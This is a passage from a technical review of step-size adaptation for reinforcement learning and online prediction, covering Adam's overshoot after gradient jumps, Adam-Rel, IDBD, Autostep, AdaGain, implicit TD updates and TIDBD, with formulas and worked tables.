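The temporary overshoots come from the mismatch between the two averages. Suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time and then becomes 10 and stays there. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, derived the size of the update, as a multiple of α, n updates after the gradient grows by a factor k:

$$u_n = \frac{\beta_1^n + k\,(1-\beta_1^n)}{\sqrt{\beta_2^n + k^2\,(1-\beta_2^n)}}$$

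The table works this out for k = 10 and the usual decay rates, ignoring ε.

| Updates since the jump | Numerator | Denominator | Update, in multiples of α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.05 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| 17 | 8.5 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 1.25 |

After the gradients jump in scale, the numerator of Adam's update reaches its new level within a few dozen steps, while the denominator takes thousands. Updates peak at 5.2 times their normal size 17 steps after the jump. Over the whole recovery, the weight moves about 1,100 normal-sized steps further than it would have without the jump.

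With these decay rates, even an enormous jump in the gradient raises Adam's update to at most about 6.6α, whereas under SGD a tenfold jump makes every update ten times larger for as long as the gradient stays large. SGD's proportionally larger update is correct if the gradient grew because the error grew. If it grew because the features grew, the effective step-size has risen and SGD may diverge.

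A fall in the gradient has the reverse effect, and it lasts longer. If gradients drop from 10 to 1, the old large gradients keep v high, and after 100 updates the weight is moving at about a tenth of its normal speed. Its speed recovers to 16% of normal after 1,000 updates and 41% after 3,000. An agent that passes through a stretch of large errors will therefore learn slowly for some time afterwards.

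### Resetting Adam's clock

The scale of gradients changes routinely in reinforcement learning, for example when DQN updates its target network or when PPO starts training on experience from a new policy. A new game or a different robot body can cause larger changes.

Ellis and colleagues argue that such a change resembles the start of training, when the averages are too small for the incoming gradients. Adam corrects for this at the start through the factors that contain t. Because t counts updates since training began, the correction has vanished late in training. Their remedy, Adam-Rel, keeps m and v but resets t to zero whenever the target changes. After a tenfold jump in gradient scale, the update starts at 0.57α and climbs towards α without exceeding it.

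If the gradient scale does not jump, Adam-Rel's reset shrinks updates that were already the right size. They fall to 0.32α immediately, reach a low of 0.15α after 12 updates and return to 0.8α only after 1,000. PPO commonly makes about 16 updates between changes of target. Over 16 updates without a jump, Adam-Rel's updates average less than a fifth the size of Adam's, which amounts to using a much smaller step-size.

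Ellis and colleagues tested the methods with DQN on ten Atari games, tuning the step-size separately for each method. Adam-Rel reached 65.7% of human performance and Adam 28.8%. Resetting the averages as well as the clock, as Kavosh Asadi and colleagues proposed in 2023, gave 23.5%. With PPO, Adam-Rel beat Adam in 33 of 55 Atari games, and its advantage was concentrated in games where Adam already did fairly well. Resetting both the averages and the clock did much worse than either Adam-Rel or Adam.

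The full reset was based on the idea that, after a change, old momentum points in the wrong direction and distorts later updates. The reset performed poorly, which is evidence against this explanation, at least for these algorithms. With PPO, the running averages also have only a few updates to build up after each reset.

The evidence for the jump itself is weaker. Ellis and colleagues recorded gradients while PPO learned Craftax-Classic, a small survival game. Under Adam, the length of the gradient rose by about 29% after the target changed, then fell below its starting level. By the formula above, even a lasting rise of 29% would increase updates by no more than 27%. The gradients of some individual weights could have jumped by more than the overall length shows, and Adam scales each weight separately. Still, Adam-Rel's gains with PPO probably come more from its smaller updates than from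 preventing overshoots. Ellis and colleagues similarly compare the effect to a schedule that shrinks the step-size within each round.

An online agent without a target network has no obvious time to reset Adam's step count, because its targets move with every update. Resetting at every update would fix the correction factors at their first values, which is the same as running uncorrected Adam with α cut to 32% of its value.

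### Matching the two decay rates

In 2023, Shibhansh Dohare, Qingfeng Lan and Rupam Mahmood proposed setting β₁ equal to β₂, a remedy that needs no reset. They were studying policy collapse, in which an agent's performance deteriorates badly when it trains for longer than its settings were tuned for.

If both averages weight the past identically, Adam's numerator cannot exceed its denominator, because an average of gradients is never larger than the square root of the average of their squares. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds for every sequence of gradients only if the two decay rates are equal. With both at 0.9, a tenfold jump in gradient scale makes the update dip to 0.58α and return to nearly α within 30 steps. Rates that are close but unequal can still keep the overshoot small. Zhou and colleagues note that recent large-scale training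 often uses 0.9 and 0.95, and with those values the overshoot after any single jump is at most about 13%.

A short memory makes Adam's denominator noisy, since it averages over only ten squared gradients. Ellis and colleagues found equal decay rates no better than ordinary Adam for PPO on Atari or Craftax, though those runs had the usual length and may have been too short for collapse to appear. *Self-Driving Car Racing* (2024), a small report on a simulated racing game, describes a PPO agent whose performance became unstable after about 600,000 steps. With both decay rates at 0.99, the agent learned faster than the others it was compared with, but still collapsed. A single project is weak evidence, but it suggests that preventing overshoots in the optimizer does not remove every cause of collapse.

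Practitioners had already adopted two simpler precautions. They clipped the length of the whole gradient before passing it to Adam, and they raised ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵, which matters when gradients are tiny. If a weight's gradient goes from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, the larger ε keeps the update below α, while the smaller one would allow it to reach about 5α. But with the larger ε, the update before the jump is only 0.09α, because when gradients are much smaller than ε, Adam behaves like SGD with a step-size of α/ε. Raising ε therefore makes Adam more stable but more dependent on the scale of the gradients, and it adds a value to tune.

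### Adam against plain gradient descent under drift

The target can also move continually instead of jumping. *Adapt or Forget* (Sahu, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) analyses how far the weights are from the best weights when the best weights move by up to Δ per step and the gradients contain noise of size σ.

Their main theorem assumes that the weights stay in a bounded region of width R, that the average gradient changes by at most L times the change in the weights, and that the noise has no heavy tails. It also assumes that Adam's rescaled gradients still point towards the best weights with a strength of at least κ. Once the initial error has faded, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the squared distance for a network with d weights is at most

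$$\frac{\Delta^2}{\kappa^2\alpha^2} \;+\; \frac{\beta_1^2L^2R^2}{\kappa^2\epsilon^2} \;+\; \frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2 d}{\kappa^2\epsilon^2} \;+\; (1-\beta_2)\,\frac{(L^2R^2+\sigma^2 d)^2}{\kappa^2\epsilon^4}$$

The first term is the lag behind the moving target. The second comes from old gradients in m and grows with β₁. The third is gradient noise, which a larger β₁ averages away. The last comes from fluctuations in the denominator, which a larger β₂ reduces. The corresponding bound for SGD has the lag and a noise term proportional to α.

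Sahu and colleagues conclude that Adam should do better when noise dominates and that SGD can do better when drift dominates. The theorem alone does not establish this, because both results are upper bounds, and the method with the higher bound may still have the smaller error. The bound for Adam is also very loose. Adam's scaling never multiplies a gradient by more than 1/ε, so κ cannot exceed L/ε, and the second term is at least β₁²R². With β₁ = 0.9 that is 0.81R², while the squared distance between any two points in the region is at most R².

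The experiments are better evidence. Sahu and colleagues compared SGD and Adam on four problems outside reinforcement learning: least squares, a small network learning to imitate another, and two other standard non-convex problems. In all four, SGD did better with high drift and low noise, and Adam did better with low drift and high noise.

*Analysis of Adam Algorithms for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Zheng, Jin and Guo, 2026) seems to reach the opposite result, but it tested a problem where the noise was much larger than the drift, a condition in which Sahu and colleagues also found Adam ahead. Five optimizers tracked five slowly drifting weights in a linear regression, and Adam had the lowest error throughout, ahead of SGD, SGD with momentum, RMSProp and AdaGrad (which divides by the accumulated size of all past gradients). Each weight's drift had a variance of 0.0001 per step, while the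 observation noise had a variance of 0.36.

The winning version of Adam also used unusual settings. Zheng and colleagues chose β₁ = 0.1 and β₂ = 0.99 based on their theory, which makes Adam nearly the same as RMSProp, and ran each competing method at a single fixed setting. Raising β₁ to the usual 0.9 made Adam's predictions worse. The lower β₁ and β₂ work for gradual drift but are not the safest settings for jumps. With them, a tenfold jump in the gradient raises the first update after the jump to 6.5α, although the excess fades about ten times faster than with the usual values.

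Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, compared optimizers at much larger scale, using reinforcement learning to train three language models of 1.7 to 8 billion weights on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. They tested each model with two limits on answer length. SGD had a higher average score than AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each update, in five of the six comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.6 points, and trailed by 1.4 in the sixth. RMSProp had the highest average of all the methods in four of the six. These differences are small. Each average covers six tests, two of which have only 30 questions, so a single answer changes the score on either of those two by 3.3 points.

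SGD needed a step-size of 0.1, compared with 10⁻⁶ for AdamW, because the gradients were tiny and AdamW's division enlarged them. In a sweep on one of the models, SGD did about equally well at 0.1 and 1, did worse at 0.01, and crashed at 10. So it tolerated a tenfold error in α there, but its best step-sizes were at least a hundred thousand times larger than the one that worked for AdamW, and anyone switching between the two methods has to search again.

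Mukherjee and colleagues offer two reasons why Adam's scaling and momentum help so little here. They found that AdamW's denominators varied 22 times less across weights than in supervised training. But this compares absolute variation, which smaller gradients in reinforcement learning reduce, and the multipliers that AdamW applied to the gradients still ranged from about 0.1 to 100. They also found that each new gradient had almost no alignment with the momentum average (a cosine similarity of −0.007, against 0.997 in supervised training), and attribute this to a changing objective. Pure noise would also give a similarity near zero, since two random directions among 430 million weights are almost always nearly perpendicular.

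These models were extensively pretrained and then trained for a few hundred updates on large batches, so the result is weak evidence about an agent that learns from scratch, one experience at a time. Gogianu, Luțu and Pascanu (2026) defend Adam for that case in *Revisiting Adam for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*. They report that the established updates of DQN and of C51, a relative of DQN that predicts a probability distribution over returns, perform well on streaming Atari. On 55 games, C51 was competitive with Stream-Q, and Adaptive Q(λ), a new method that adds eligibility traces, beat both and reached nearly twice the human baseline. These results conflict with the near-random scores that Elsayed and colleagues measured for DQN1, which also used Adam.

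Gogianu and colleagues attribute good performance to a loss with a bounded derivative and to updates scaled by the variance of the gradient, as in Adam. The bounded derivative is consistent with the jump calculation, because it limits how much a sudden large error can enlarge the gradient. It does not limit growth in the features, which also affect the gradient.

### When the weights grow

An optimizer can also respond too little to change. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a repeating sequence of Atari games and found that they gradually lost the ability to learn good policies. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, meaning that a network becomes worse at learning new things after long training. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found it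 in both image classification and reinforcement learning, across many networks and training methods. The deep networks eventually learned no better than a shallow one.

Weights tend to grow during training, which makes updates of the same size matter less. The effect is easiest to calculate for a layer followed by normalization, where multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged, so only their direction matters. If the weights have length 5, an update of length 0.5 at right angles to them turns them by 5.7 degrees. If the weights grow to length 50, Adam's update is still about 0.5 long and turns them by only 0.57 degrees. SGD's update shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05, because the gradient of such a layer shrinks as its weights grow, and it turns the weights by only 0.057 degrees.

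*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) defines the effective learning rate as α divided by the norm of the weights for Adam, and by the square of that norm for SGD. It measures how far an update rotates the weights. This differs from the effective step-size, but weight growth lowers both.

In a normalized layer, the weights grow almost automatically because the gradient is always perpendicular to them, so by Pythagoras's theorem every SGD update makes them longer. If weights of length 1 receive a million perpendicular updates of length 0.01 each, their length grows to about 10. The ratio of update length to weight length falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of updates, as it would under a decaying step-size schedule. This can be useful for a fixed task, but for a moving target it has the same drawback as any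 decaying step-size.

Lyle and colleagues' earlier remedy, Normalize-and-Project, inserts normalization layers and rescales each layer's weights to their original length after every update, so that the step-size schedule controls the ratio directly. In the 2025 study, they also re-warmed the step size, periodically raising α and letting it decay again, so that the network could overwrite old features.

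The first test of this used a small network learning addition modulo 117 from a fifth of the possible sums. Such a network soon memorizes its examples but may get new sums right only much later, if at all. Raising α far enough made the network get new sums right, even after several hundred thousand updates with α too low for that to happen.

A network trained for 70 passes on a random part of an image dataset and then for 70 more on all of it usually ends up less accurate than one trained on all the data from the start. With re-warming and rescaled weights, their networks reached the same final accuracy whether they had started with 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. Raising α in the same way without controlling the weights' length worked less well, which supports the idea that weight growth was part of the problem.

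In reinforcement learning, the results were mixed. For Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, with one update for every four game steps, repeated re-warming did about as well as a single gradual decay of the step-size. With one update per game step, a DQN agent whose α cycled between 10⁻⁶ and 6.25 × 10⁻⁵ did better than agents with α fixed at either value in several games, but became unstable in others, including Seaquest. That agent's weights were not rescaled, so its gains are stronger evidence that varying α helps than that weight growth had been limiting performance. The best results came from ten cycles of re-warming, followed by a constant low step-size for the rest of training.

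Lyle and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning changes most at the beginning, so an agent benefits from large updates early and small ones later. This suits a game that stays the same for 200 million frames, but an agent whose task may change at any time must keep re-warming on schedule. In the image experiments they also used a detector that raises α when the loss changes suddenly. With either method, the designer must choose a high value, a low value and a rule for moving between them, instead of a single α.

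## One step-size per input: the 1992 tracking experiment

Re-warming raises and lowers α for every weight at once, on a schedule a person has to design. Sutton (1992), in *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*, instead gave each weight its own step-size and learned it from the data. The method, Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta (IDBD), became the starting point for later meta-gradient methods in reinforcement learning. Sutton tested it on a simpler problem in which the learner only predicts a number, with no actions or rewards.

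### Five inputs that matter and fifteen that do not

At each step the learner receives 20 inputs, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It predicts a number y as a weighted sum of the inputs and then receives the true y. The true y is also a weighted sum of the inputs, but 15 of its weights are always 0 and the other five are each +1 or −1. Every 20 steps, one of the five changes sign. The learner is not told which inputs matter or when a sign has changed.

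The targets contain no noise, so the difficulty lies in assigning blame. When a true weight flips, the prediction is wrong, and gradient descent moves every weight in proportion to its input, including the 15 that should stay at 0. Let e be the list of differences between the true weights and the learned ones. The error is then δ = e·x, and one update with a single step-size α changes the squared length of e from ‖e‖² to

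$$\|e\|^2 - 2\alpha\delta^2 + \alpha^2\delta^2\|x\|^2$$

Averaged over the inputs, this update multiplies ‖e‖² by 1 − 2α + (n+2)α², where n is the number of inputs. The last term is the error added by adjusting every weight, and it grows with n. With 20 inputs, the best α removes 1/22 of ‖e‖² per step. A learner that knew which five inputs mattered, and left the other weights at 0, could remove 1/7. Over the 20 steps between flips, the first learner would remove 61% of ‖e‖² and the second 95%.

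Once the flips add to ‖e‖² as fast as the updates reduce it, the average squared prediction error is

$$\frac{1-g}{(1-0.6\,g)\;5\alpha\,\bigl(2-(n+2)\alpha\bigr)}, \qquad g=(1-\alpha)^{20}$$

Minimizing this over α gives the best error a fixed step-size can reach.

| Learner | α for the 5 relevant inputs | α for the 15 others | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
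| Best single step-size | 0.034 | 0.034 | 3.35 |
| Best separate step-sizes | 0.14 | 0 | 1.37 |

With 95 irrelevant inputs instead of 15, the formula gives an error of at least 5 for every step-size, so no single step-size would beat a learner that always predicts 0. Separate step-sizes would still reach an error of 1.37.

Degris and colleagues ran the task for 200,000 steps, and IDBD did as well as the learner in the last row, which they call the oracle because it is given the list of inputs to ignore. So IDBD's error was near 1.4, against about 3.4 for the best single step-size. Sutton had also reported that IDBD found the optimal step-sizes. On other tasks with many irrelevant inputs, *Evidence That Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta Is an Attribute-Efficient Linear Learner* found that IDBD performed similarly to Winnow, an algorithm whose number of mistakes grows only logarithmically with the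 number of inputs.

### Deriving the three updates

IDBD keeps a longer memory than an older method, which multiplied each weight's current gradient by its previous one and raised the step-size if the product was positive. Mahmood (2010) points out in *Automatic Step-size Adaptation in Incremental Supervised Learning* that the older method ignores all but the latest effect of a step-size, and that it fails completely for an input that alternates between 0 and 1, because the product is then always zero.

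Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta (IDBD) stores each step-size as α_i = exp(β_i) and learns β_i. The exponential keeps α_i positive and makes changes proportional, so adding 0.1 to β_i raises α_i by about 10.5% whatever the size of α_i. The memory h_i approximates the derivative of w_i with respect to β_i, which measures how different the weight would be now if its step-size had been slightly larger all along.

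The error is δ = y − w·x. Gradient descent on ½δ² with respect to β_i moves β_i in the direction

$$-\frac{\partial}{\partial \beta_i}\,\tfrac12\delta^2 \;=\; \delta\sum_j x_j\frac{\partial w_j}{\partial\beta_i} \;\approx\; \delta\,x_i h_i$$

The approximation ignores the effect of each weight's step-size on the other weights, which keeps the computation per step proportional to the number of inputs, as in ordinary gradient descent. Without it, the learner would have to maintain a derivative for every pair of weights, which means 400 numbers here and a trillion for a million inputs.

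Differentiating the weight update w_i + α_iδx_i with respect to β_i gives the rule for h_i. The old weight contributes h_i, the step-size contributes α_iδx_i, and the error contributes −α_ix_i²h_i, because a larger weight would have left a smaller error. For each new example, IDBD therefore computes

$$\beta_i \leftarrow \beta_i + \mu\,\delta\,x_i h_i, \qquad \alpha_i = e^{\beta_i}$$

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha_i\,\delta\,x_i$$

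$$h_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha_i x_i^2)\,h_i + \alpha_i\,\delta\,x_i$$

where μ is the meta-step-size, and the factor in brackets becomes 0 if it would be negative. Sutton also interprets this as a running form of cross-validation. Each example tests the weights before they have learned from it, so the step-sizes answer for errors on unseen data.

### Working through a few updates

Two runs each use a single input that is always 1, a weight that starts at 0, α = 0.1 and μ = 0.1. The target stays at 2 in one run and alternates between 2 and −2 in the other.

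| Update | Steady target: δ | h before the update | α used | Alternating target: δ | h before the update | α used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.1000 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.1000 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 0.200 | 0.1037 | −2.20 | 0.200 | 0.0957 |
| 3 | 1.61 | 0.366 | 0.1100 | 2.01 | −0.030 | 0.0951 |

The first update does not change α because h is still 0. It moves the weight to 0.2 and sets h to 0.2. If the target stays at 2, the second error is 1.8. It has the same sign as h, so a larger first step would have left a smaller error. The second update adds μ × 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.036 to β, which raises α by 3.7%. If the target switches to −2, the second error is −2.2 and the first step was in the wrong direction. The product of the error and h is −0.44, and α falls by 4.3%.

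The same arithmetic distinguishes relevant from irrelevant inputs when there are 20 of them. On average, δx_i equals the error in weight i alone, because the contributions of the other inputs cancel. An irrelevant weight should be 0, so any change from recent updates is error, and the next gradients tend to have the opposite sign to that change. The product δx_ih_i is then negative on average, and α_i falls. A weight whose true value has just changed sign is wrong by about 2. Until it catches up, recent updates and new gradients have the same sign, so α_i rises.

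### Why Adam cannot tell the inputs apart

In the same experiment, Degris and colleagues found that Adam and RMSProp did slightly worse than SGD with the best single step-size, and far worse than IDBD. Adam and RMSProp scale each weight's update separately, but here all 20 weights share the same δ and their inputs have the same variance, so they end up with nearly the same step-size.

The small differences that remain are in the wrong direction. Just after a flip, when one weight is wrong by 2 and the rest are correct, the squared gradient averages 12 for the wrong weight and 4 for each of the others. Dividing by the gradient's size therefore gives the smallest step-size to the only weight that needs to change.

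Degris and colleagues also show this on a version with two inputs, one whose true weight is 0 and one whose weight may flip every 20 steps. They measured the error of many pairs of fixed step-sizes over a million steps each and found that the best pair was 0 and about 0.33. RMSProp moved the two step-sizes up or down together, and in two of three runs it ended further from the best pair than it started. IDBD moved towards the best pair from each starting point.

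Normalization can still be useful because it corrects for inputs of different sizes. Both experiments gave every input the same variance, so there were no such differences to correct.

### The parameter that replaces α

IDBD can diverge if its initial step-size or meta-step-size is badly chosen. Its only safeguard, the bracket in the rule for h_i, applies to one input at a time, but overshooting depends on the effective step-size, which is the sum of α_ix_i² over all inputs. If every α_i starts at 0.1 in the 20-input task, this sum averages 2 and ‖e‖² grows by about 2% per step. IDBD then avoids divergence only if it reduces the step-sizes before the errors become large.

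Large errors also affect the step-sizes. Suppose the usual change in β is 0.05. After two errors in a row that are each ten times the usual size, δ and h are both about ten times larger, so the change is about 5. Because α_i is the exponential of β_i, that multiplies the step-size by almost 150.

The same squaring makes the best μ depend on the units of the problem. If every target is ten times larger, so are δ and h, and μ has to be a hundred times smaller to produce the same changes in α. The best fixed α stays the same. Degris and colleagues repeated their experiment with true weights of ±0.1 and ±10, and the best μ for IDBD shifted by five orders of magnitude across this range, while the best step-size for SGD did not shift.

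Mahmood measured the problem on simulated and real data. The simulated task came from another of Sutton's 1992 papers. It also has 20 inputs of which five matter, but the five true weights follow a random walk with variance 1 per step, and the targets are noisy. The best single step-size gave a root-mean-square error slightly above 10. Mahmood describes IDBD as at least twice as good, which probably refers to squared error, since even ideal constant step-sizes for each input would reduce the root-mean-square error only to about 6. Making the drift or the inputs ten times larger moved the best μ from about 10⁻⁴ to about 10⁻⁶.

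The real data came from Critterbot, a mobile robot that moved at random in a closed pen while the computer recorded its 56 sensors every hundredth of a second. For each of six sensors, the learner had to predict the next reading from all the current ones. IDBD with a tuned μ beat the best fixed step-size on all six, and on an infrared distance sensor its error was about a quarter as large. But the best μ was about 10⁻⁴ for a motor's speed and below 10⁻⁸ for an acceleration sensor. The useful range of μ was narrow for each sensor, with large errors below it and divergence above it.

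### Autostep's two repairs

Mahmood's remedy was Autostep, which normalizes the changes to β and caps the effective step-size. For each weight it keeps a running maximum of the size of the meta-gradient:

$$v_i \leftarrow \max\bigl(|\delta x_i h_i|,\; v_i + \lambda\alpha_i x_i^2(|\delta x_i h_i| - v_i)\bigr)$$

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i \exp\!\left(\mu\,\frac{\delta x_i h_i}{v_i}\right)$$

The value v_i rises immediately to any new peak and then falls slowly at a rate set by λ (unrelated to the trace parameter), so the fraction always lies between −1 and 1. With μ = 0.01, no step-size can change by more than about 1% per example, however large the error. Multiplying every target by ten does not change the step-sizes.

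Autostep then sums α_ix_i² over all inputs and, if the sum exceeds 1, divides every α_i by it. After this division, the update removes the whole error on that example without overshooting. If 20 inputs all equal 1 and every α_i is 0.1, the sum is 2 and each α_i becomes 0.05. Autostep keeps the smaller values, so the cap also corrects an initial step-size that is too large. *Adaptive Step-Size for Online Temporal Difference Learning* derives an upper bound on α to prevent overshooting in linear TD learning.

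Mahmood added the repairs one at a time on three simulated problems and the six sensors, and recorded where the best μ lay.

| Version | Best μ, simulated problems | Best μ, robot sensors |
|---|---|---|
| IDBD | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Normalized by a running average | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Normalized by a running maximum | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | about 10⁻³ |
| Running maximum and cap (Autostep) | about 10⁻² | about 10⁻² |

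The running average was not enough because it reacts too late to a sudden spike. The running maximum handled spikes, but the μ that worked on the simulated problems still made the learner unstable on the robot. Adding the cap fixed this.

Mahmood then tried Autostep on six new prediction problems from the robot, leaving the inputs at their original, very different scales. A meta-step-size of 0.01 again came close to the best result on all of them. Using one setting for all 15 problems is a strict test of robustness, although 12 of them came from a single robot. On the original nine problems, any initial step-size from 0.01 to 100 worked about equally well, and none that Mahmood tried caused divergence. Changing λ from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁴ made little difference. Mahmood, Sutton and colleagues (2012) published the method as *Tuning-Free Step-Size Adaptation*.

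Autostep gave up some accuracy for this robustness. On the simulated problems, its best error was higher than that of a carefully tuned IDBD, though still lower than that of any fixed step-size. A cap on the effective step-size matters most when a task changes quickly and requires large updates.

The robot results are also weaker evidence for learning separate step-sizes than they appear. On many of the six original sensors, Autostep with μ = 10⁻¹¹ was almost as good as tuned IDBD. At that value the meta-gradient could change a step-size by no more than about one part in a million over a run of 100,000 examples. In effect, only the cap changed the step-sizes, and it shrinks them all by the same factor. The cap alone probably did well because a fixed α has to be small enough for the largest inputs in all the data, while a capped one only has to suit the largest inputs so far in its own run.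 The simulated problems, where 15 inputs are known to be irrelevant, are better evidence for separate step-sizes.

### AdaGain and the comparison with normalizing optimizers

IDBD's derivation assumes a linear predictor and a squared error. *Meta-descent for Online, Continual Prediction* (Jacobsen, Schlegel and colleagues, 2019) introduces AdaGain, a method designed to work with almost any update rule, including TD updates, which are not the gradient of any fixed error function. If the learner's update is w ← w + αΔ, with a separate α for each weight, AdaGain adjusts the step-sizes to make the expected value of ‖Δ‖² small. Because Δ excludes the step-size, AdaGain cannot reduce it just by shrinking α. It has to keep the weights where little correction is needed. For the linear predictor in Sutton's task, Δ is δx, so AdaGain's objective is the squared error weighted by ‖x‖².

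Like IDBD, AdaGain keeps an estimate of how past step-sizes have affected the weights, and it ignores the effects between different weights to reduce computation. It adds a forgetting rate for old gradients, which the user must also choose.

Jacobsen and colleagues compared AdaGain and older meta-gradient methods with AdaGrad, RMSProp and AMSGrad (a variant of Adam whose denominator can never shrink). In one test, the methods tracked the drifting number from noisy observations, but both the drift and the noise changed periodically. The test ran for three billion steps, which took more than 24 hours. AdaGain and several other methods matched the best step-size. AdaGrad failed, as expected of a method that can only lower its step-size. Stochastic Meta-Descent, a generalization of IDBD to nonlinear predictors, diverged after about eight million steps, so it would have looked successful in a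 shorter experiment.

A parameter sweep on the same problem repeated the pattern in Mahmood's data. IDBD could reach a lower error than AdaGain, but only with a tiny fraction of its settings, while AdaGain did well with many.

The normalizing methods did better on fixed optimization problems with large flat regions, where the meta-gradient methods failed. Jacobsen and colleagues reason that a surface that is hard to descend by changing the weights is also hard to descend by changing the step-sizes. They therefore ran AdaGain on top of RMSProp, so that RMSProp does the scaling and AdaGain learns the step-sizes. This combination did well on both kinds of problem. Degris and colleagues also suggest combining the two approaches.

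AdaGain on top of RMSProp learned to predict sensor readings faster than AMSGrad on 3.4 hours of recorded robot data, with step-sizes tuned for both methods. The difference was clearest for a heat sensor whose targets exceeded a million. AMSGrad took more than 12,000 steps to get near them, probably because α limits the size of its updates, as in Adam. After that, the two methods tracked the sensor about equally well.

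### Fixed features and given targets

The gains on Sutton's task come from a setting where the same five inputs matter from beginning to end, so a step-size that has fallen almost to zero never has to rise again. In a deep network, a feature that is useless now may become useful once earlier layers have changed. IDBD would be slow to raise its step-size, because h_i is proportional to α_i, which makes the signal for raising a small step-size weak. In Mahmood's simulated problems, IDBD runs that began with a very low step-size were still doing worse after 20,000 examples. Autostep's normalization strengthens the signal, but with μ = 0.01 it still needs at least 690 examples to raise a step-size from 0.0001 to 0.1.

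The targets are also simpler than in reinforcement learning. IDBD's derivation treats the target y as independent of the weights, so changing w_i changes only the prediction. In TD learning, changing w_i also changes the target, and the eligibility trace replaces x_i in the weight update. Both differences change the derivative that h_i is supposed to approximate.

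## Predicting Atari rewards: SwiftTD

The target in TD learning also arrives in pieces, so a TD learner cannot judge a step-size from a single error, as IDBD does. TD(λ) aims at the λ-return, an average of targets that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, each counting λ times as much as the one before. If the weights stay fixed, the gap between the λ-return and the prediction for the state at time t is a weighted sum of TD errors, most of which lie in the future:

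$$G^\lambda_t - \hat v(S_t) = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With the mountain-car value γλ = 0.792, the first error gets only about a fifth of the total weight, and reaching 90% takes ten steps. At time t, the learner therefore can't determine whether its prediction was too high or too low, or whether a larger step-size would have improved it.

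### Limits on a shared step-size

In 2012 William Dabney and Andrew Barto avoided the problem by calculating the largest safe step-size instead of learning the best one. Suppose the learner has just updated its weights by αδz after moving from a state with features x to one with features x′. If it recalculates the TD error for the same transition, it gets

$$\delta_{\text{new}} = \delta\,\bigl(1 - \alpha\, z\cdot(x - \gamma x')\bigr)$$

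The error keeps its sign as long as α is at most 1/(z·(x − γx′)). The method starts with a large α and lowers it whenever a transition's limit is below the current α.

In mountain car with 16 active tiles, γ = 0.99 and no trace, the limit on α is about 0.24 for a transition that keeps 12 of the 16 tiles. This is nearly four times what the limit would be if the target stayed fixed, because the target moves in the same direction as the prediction. The limit for a transition to 16 new tiles is 1/16. Since α never rises, one such transition keeps it at 1/16 or less from then on.

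Dabney and Barto reported in *Adaptive Step-Size for Online Temporal Difference Learning* that their rule beat all existing methods, including Autostep, and had no meta-parameters to tune. However, the rule can only lower the step-size, which suits a fixed task with fixed features. In a network, one feature vector with an unusually large norm early in training would slow learning permanently.

Tamar, Mannor and colleagues (2014), in *Implicit Temporal Differences*, shrink each update separately. Their method writes the TD(λ) update so that the current prediction uses the weights as they will be after the update. The new weights then appear on both sides of the equation, which has an exact solution:

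$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\alpha}{1 + \alpha\|z\|^2}\,\delta z$$

This takes no more computation than ordinary TD(λ). Without an eligibility trace, an update that would otherwise remove a fraction a of the error now removes a/(1 + a). An effective step-size of 0.1 becomes 0.09, one of 2 becomes 0.67, and one of 48 becomes 0.98, so no choice of α can make a prediction overshoot a fixed target.

Tamar and colleagues tested this inside Sarsa(λ), a control method that learns the value of each action and uses the value of the action it takes next in its target. On puddle world, a small navigation task, both ordinary Sarsa(λ) and the version with Dabney and Barto's limit became unstable at step-sizes above 0.1. The implicit version was stable at every step-size they tried. Results were similar on cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

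Their stability analysis assumed that every reward was zero. In *Stabilizing Temporal Difference Learning via Implicit Stochastic Recursion*, Kim, Toulis and Laber (2025) removed this assumption and proved that the implicit method converges. They also bounded its error after a finite number of steps, for step-sizes that shrink as 1/nˢ with s between ½ and 1, whatever the initial step-size. Those bounds require a projection, which pulls the weights back whenever they leave a chosen region.

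*Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (Kim, Cho and Laber, 2025) extended the method to agents that maximize average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. In this setting, the TD error includes a running estimate of the average reward, which the learner must also update. The paper tested constant step-sizes from 0.1 to 3.0 on a synthetic problem with 100 states, using 50 runs of 2,000 steps each. As the step-size approached 2, the error of ordinary TD(λ) exploded, while the error of the implicit version grew only modestly.

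However, the errors of both methods started rising at a step-size of about 0.3. With the implicit update, a bad step-size did much less harm, but users still had to find a good one to get the lowest error. This is consistent with the theory, in which the bound holds for every constant step-size but contains a term that grows with the step-size.

### TIDBD

Kearney and colleagues extended IDBD to TD learning and gave every feature a step-size that can rise or fall. Their method, TIDBD, uses the trace z_i in the weight update and in the memory h_i, but adjusts the step-size using the current feature:

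$$\beta_i \leftarrow \beta_i + \mu\,\delta\,x_i h_i, \qquad \alpha_i = e^{\beta_i}$$

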